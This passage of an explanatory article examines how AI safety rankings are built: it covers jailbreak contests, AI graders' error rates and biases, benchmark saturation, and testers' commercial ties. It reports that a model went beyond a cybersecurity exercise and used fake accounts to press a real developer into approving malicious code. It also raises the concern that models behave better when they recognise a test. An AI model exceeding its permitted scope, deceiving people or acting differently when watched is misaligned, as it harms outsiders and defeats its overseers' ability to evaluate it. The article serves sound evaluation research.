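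The overlap is even smaller for older models. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks in July, also did well in Arena's overall agent ranking of 13 August. It scored 10.86% above the baseline, close to the 12.19% of the leader, Claude Opus 5 (Arena, 2026).

xAI's models fared very differently under two definitions of safety. Grok 4.5 was the cheapest of FAR.AI's four models to break, and about ten weeks later Grok 4.7 was among the leaders of Arena's Alignment Index. xAI may have improved its safeguards in between. But both results could also be true of a single model, because an agent that follows its user's wishes closely will serve a criminal closely too, unless something stops it.

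A firm answer would need every ranking to include the same versions of perhaps 20 models, at the same settings. Arena lists some models at several effort levels, and the level can affect the score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1,380 on the Coding Index at the highest level and 1,315 at a lower one.

### Errors these methods can make

An AI grader's mistakes matter most for the safest models. Suppose the grader in Arena's sandbox wrongly marks 2% of safe runs as harmful and misses 10% of harmful ones. A measured harm rate of 3.6% would then correspond to a true rate of 1.8%, and more than half of the runs marked harmful would be mistakes. At the other end of the table, a measured rate of 44.2% would correspond to a true rate of 48%, a proportionally much smaller error.

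Graders may also favour some models over others. Arena found in September that AI judges pick their own answers 70% more often than humans do, and Pasch's comparison showed that they rate ethical refusals more favourably than voters do. The bias may be smaller when graders decide whether a run helped a criminal, because that is a narrower task than choosing the better of two answers. Grading each run with models from several developers would show how much the bias affects the results.

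Two tests with the same name can also measure different things. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* describes a set of 400 harmful requests that researchers have used in at least two ways. The original version disguises the requests with 16 attack methods and grades the replies with a classifier. A later leaderboard sends the requests undisguised and grades the replies with a different classifier. Stanford AIMS now lists HarmBench as saturated, meaning that scores are too tightly bunched at one end to distinguish models well.

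The choice of prompts also affects the ranking. Arena's 735 requests reflect what its visitors happened to ask for, so a danger that few of them tried would have little effect on the scores. Standing instructions can change the results too. In *FraudBench*, an instruction to obey the law lowered fraud rates, while instructions to maximise profit and to act independently raised them. The same model could therefore look honest or dishonest depending on which company's instructions it was following.

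The testers have commercial ties. Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, and announced the Alignment Index with a $200 million funding round. Artificial Analysis launched its index with a list of AI risks drawn up with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both make models. Gray Swan was another partner, so these two rankings are not entirely independent of each other. Outsiders can't easily check for favouritism when the questions are private, but developers could train on the questions if they were published. An auditor with access to the questions and the graded runs could check for favouritism without making the questions public.

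A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a cybersecurity exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because their training had improved or because they recognised that they were being tested.

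AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, as was its normal practice at the time. Arena's offline sandbox protects outsiders from such incidents, but a model could infer from the missing connection that it is being tested. If some models recognise sandboxes more readily than others, they could rank higher without being safer.

Real sessions largely avoid this problem, as *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* points out, which is the best argument for building the Alignment Index from them. Their drawback is that most users never ask for anything dangerous. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls tests for misalignment "still nascent", because it is harder to find out whether a model will misbehave than whether it can.

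### Where people still help

Crowds are good at finding failures. Since September 2024, Gray Swan has run 19 public contests in which people try to get past models' safeguards, and it has paid out more than a million dollars in prizes. It evaluates the models anonymously and uses attacks from the contests in its tests. According to its site, 4,508 participants have made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models. Only about a quarter of the participants (1,179) ever succeeded, so a casual visitor's failure to break a model is weak evidence that it is safe.

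These contests need much less agreement than voting does. If one participant in a thousand finds a way to get instructions for a weapon, the finding counts once an expert confirms it, whereas in a vote the 999 who saw nothing wrong would outweigh that person.

Arena's safety rankings still depend on its visitors, who supplied the tasks for the Alignment Index and the dangerous requests for the sandbox, much as they supply prompts for battles. This lets Arena keep its tests current as people find new uses for agents.

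People can also check the tests themselves. Legal experts validated *FraudBench*'s scenarios, and 996 people provided a human baseline. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) had human raters confirm that the scenarios behind Prolific's alignment leaderboard were realistic. Those scenarios give models conflicting instructions and simulated tools.

The most useful check may be for experts to reread the grader's decisions. Inkling 2 Small's rate of 3.6% comes from about 132 runs that the grader flagged as harmful, few enough for the experts to read every one and remove the false alarms. They could also read a random 300 of the other 3,543 to look for harmful runs that the grader missed. If they found none, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 of those 3,543 runs were harmful.
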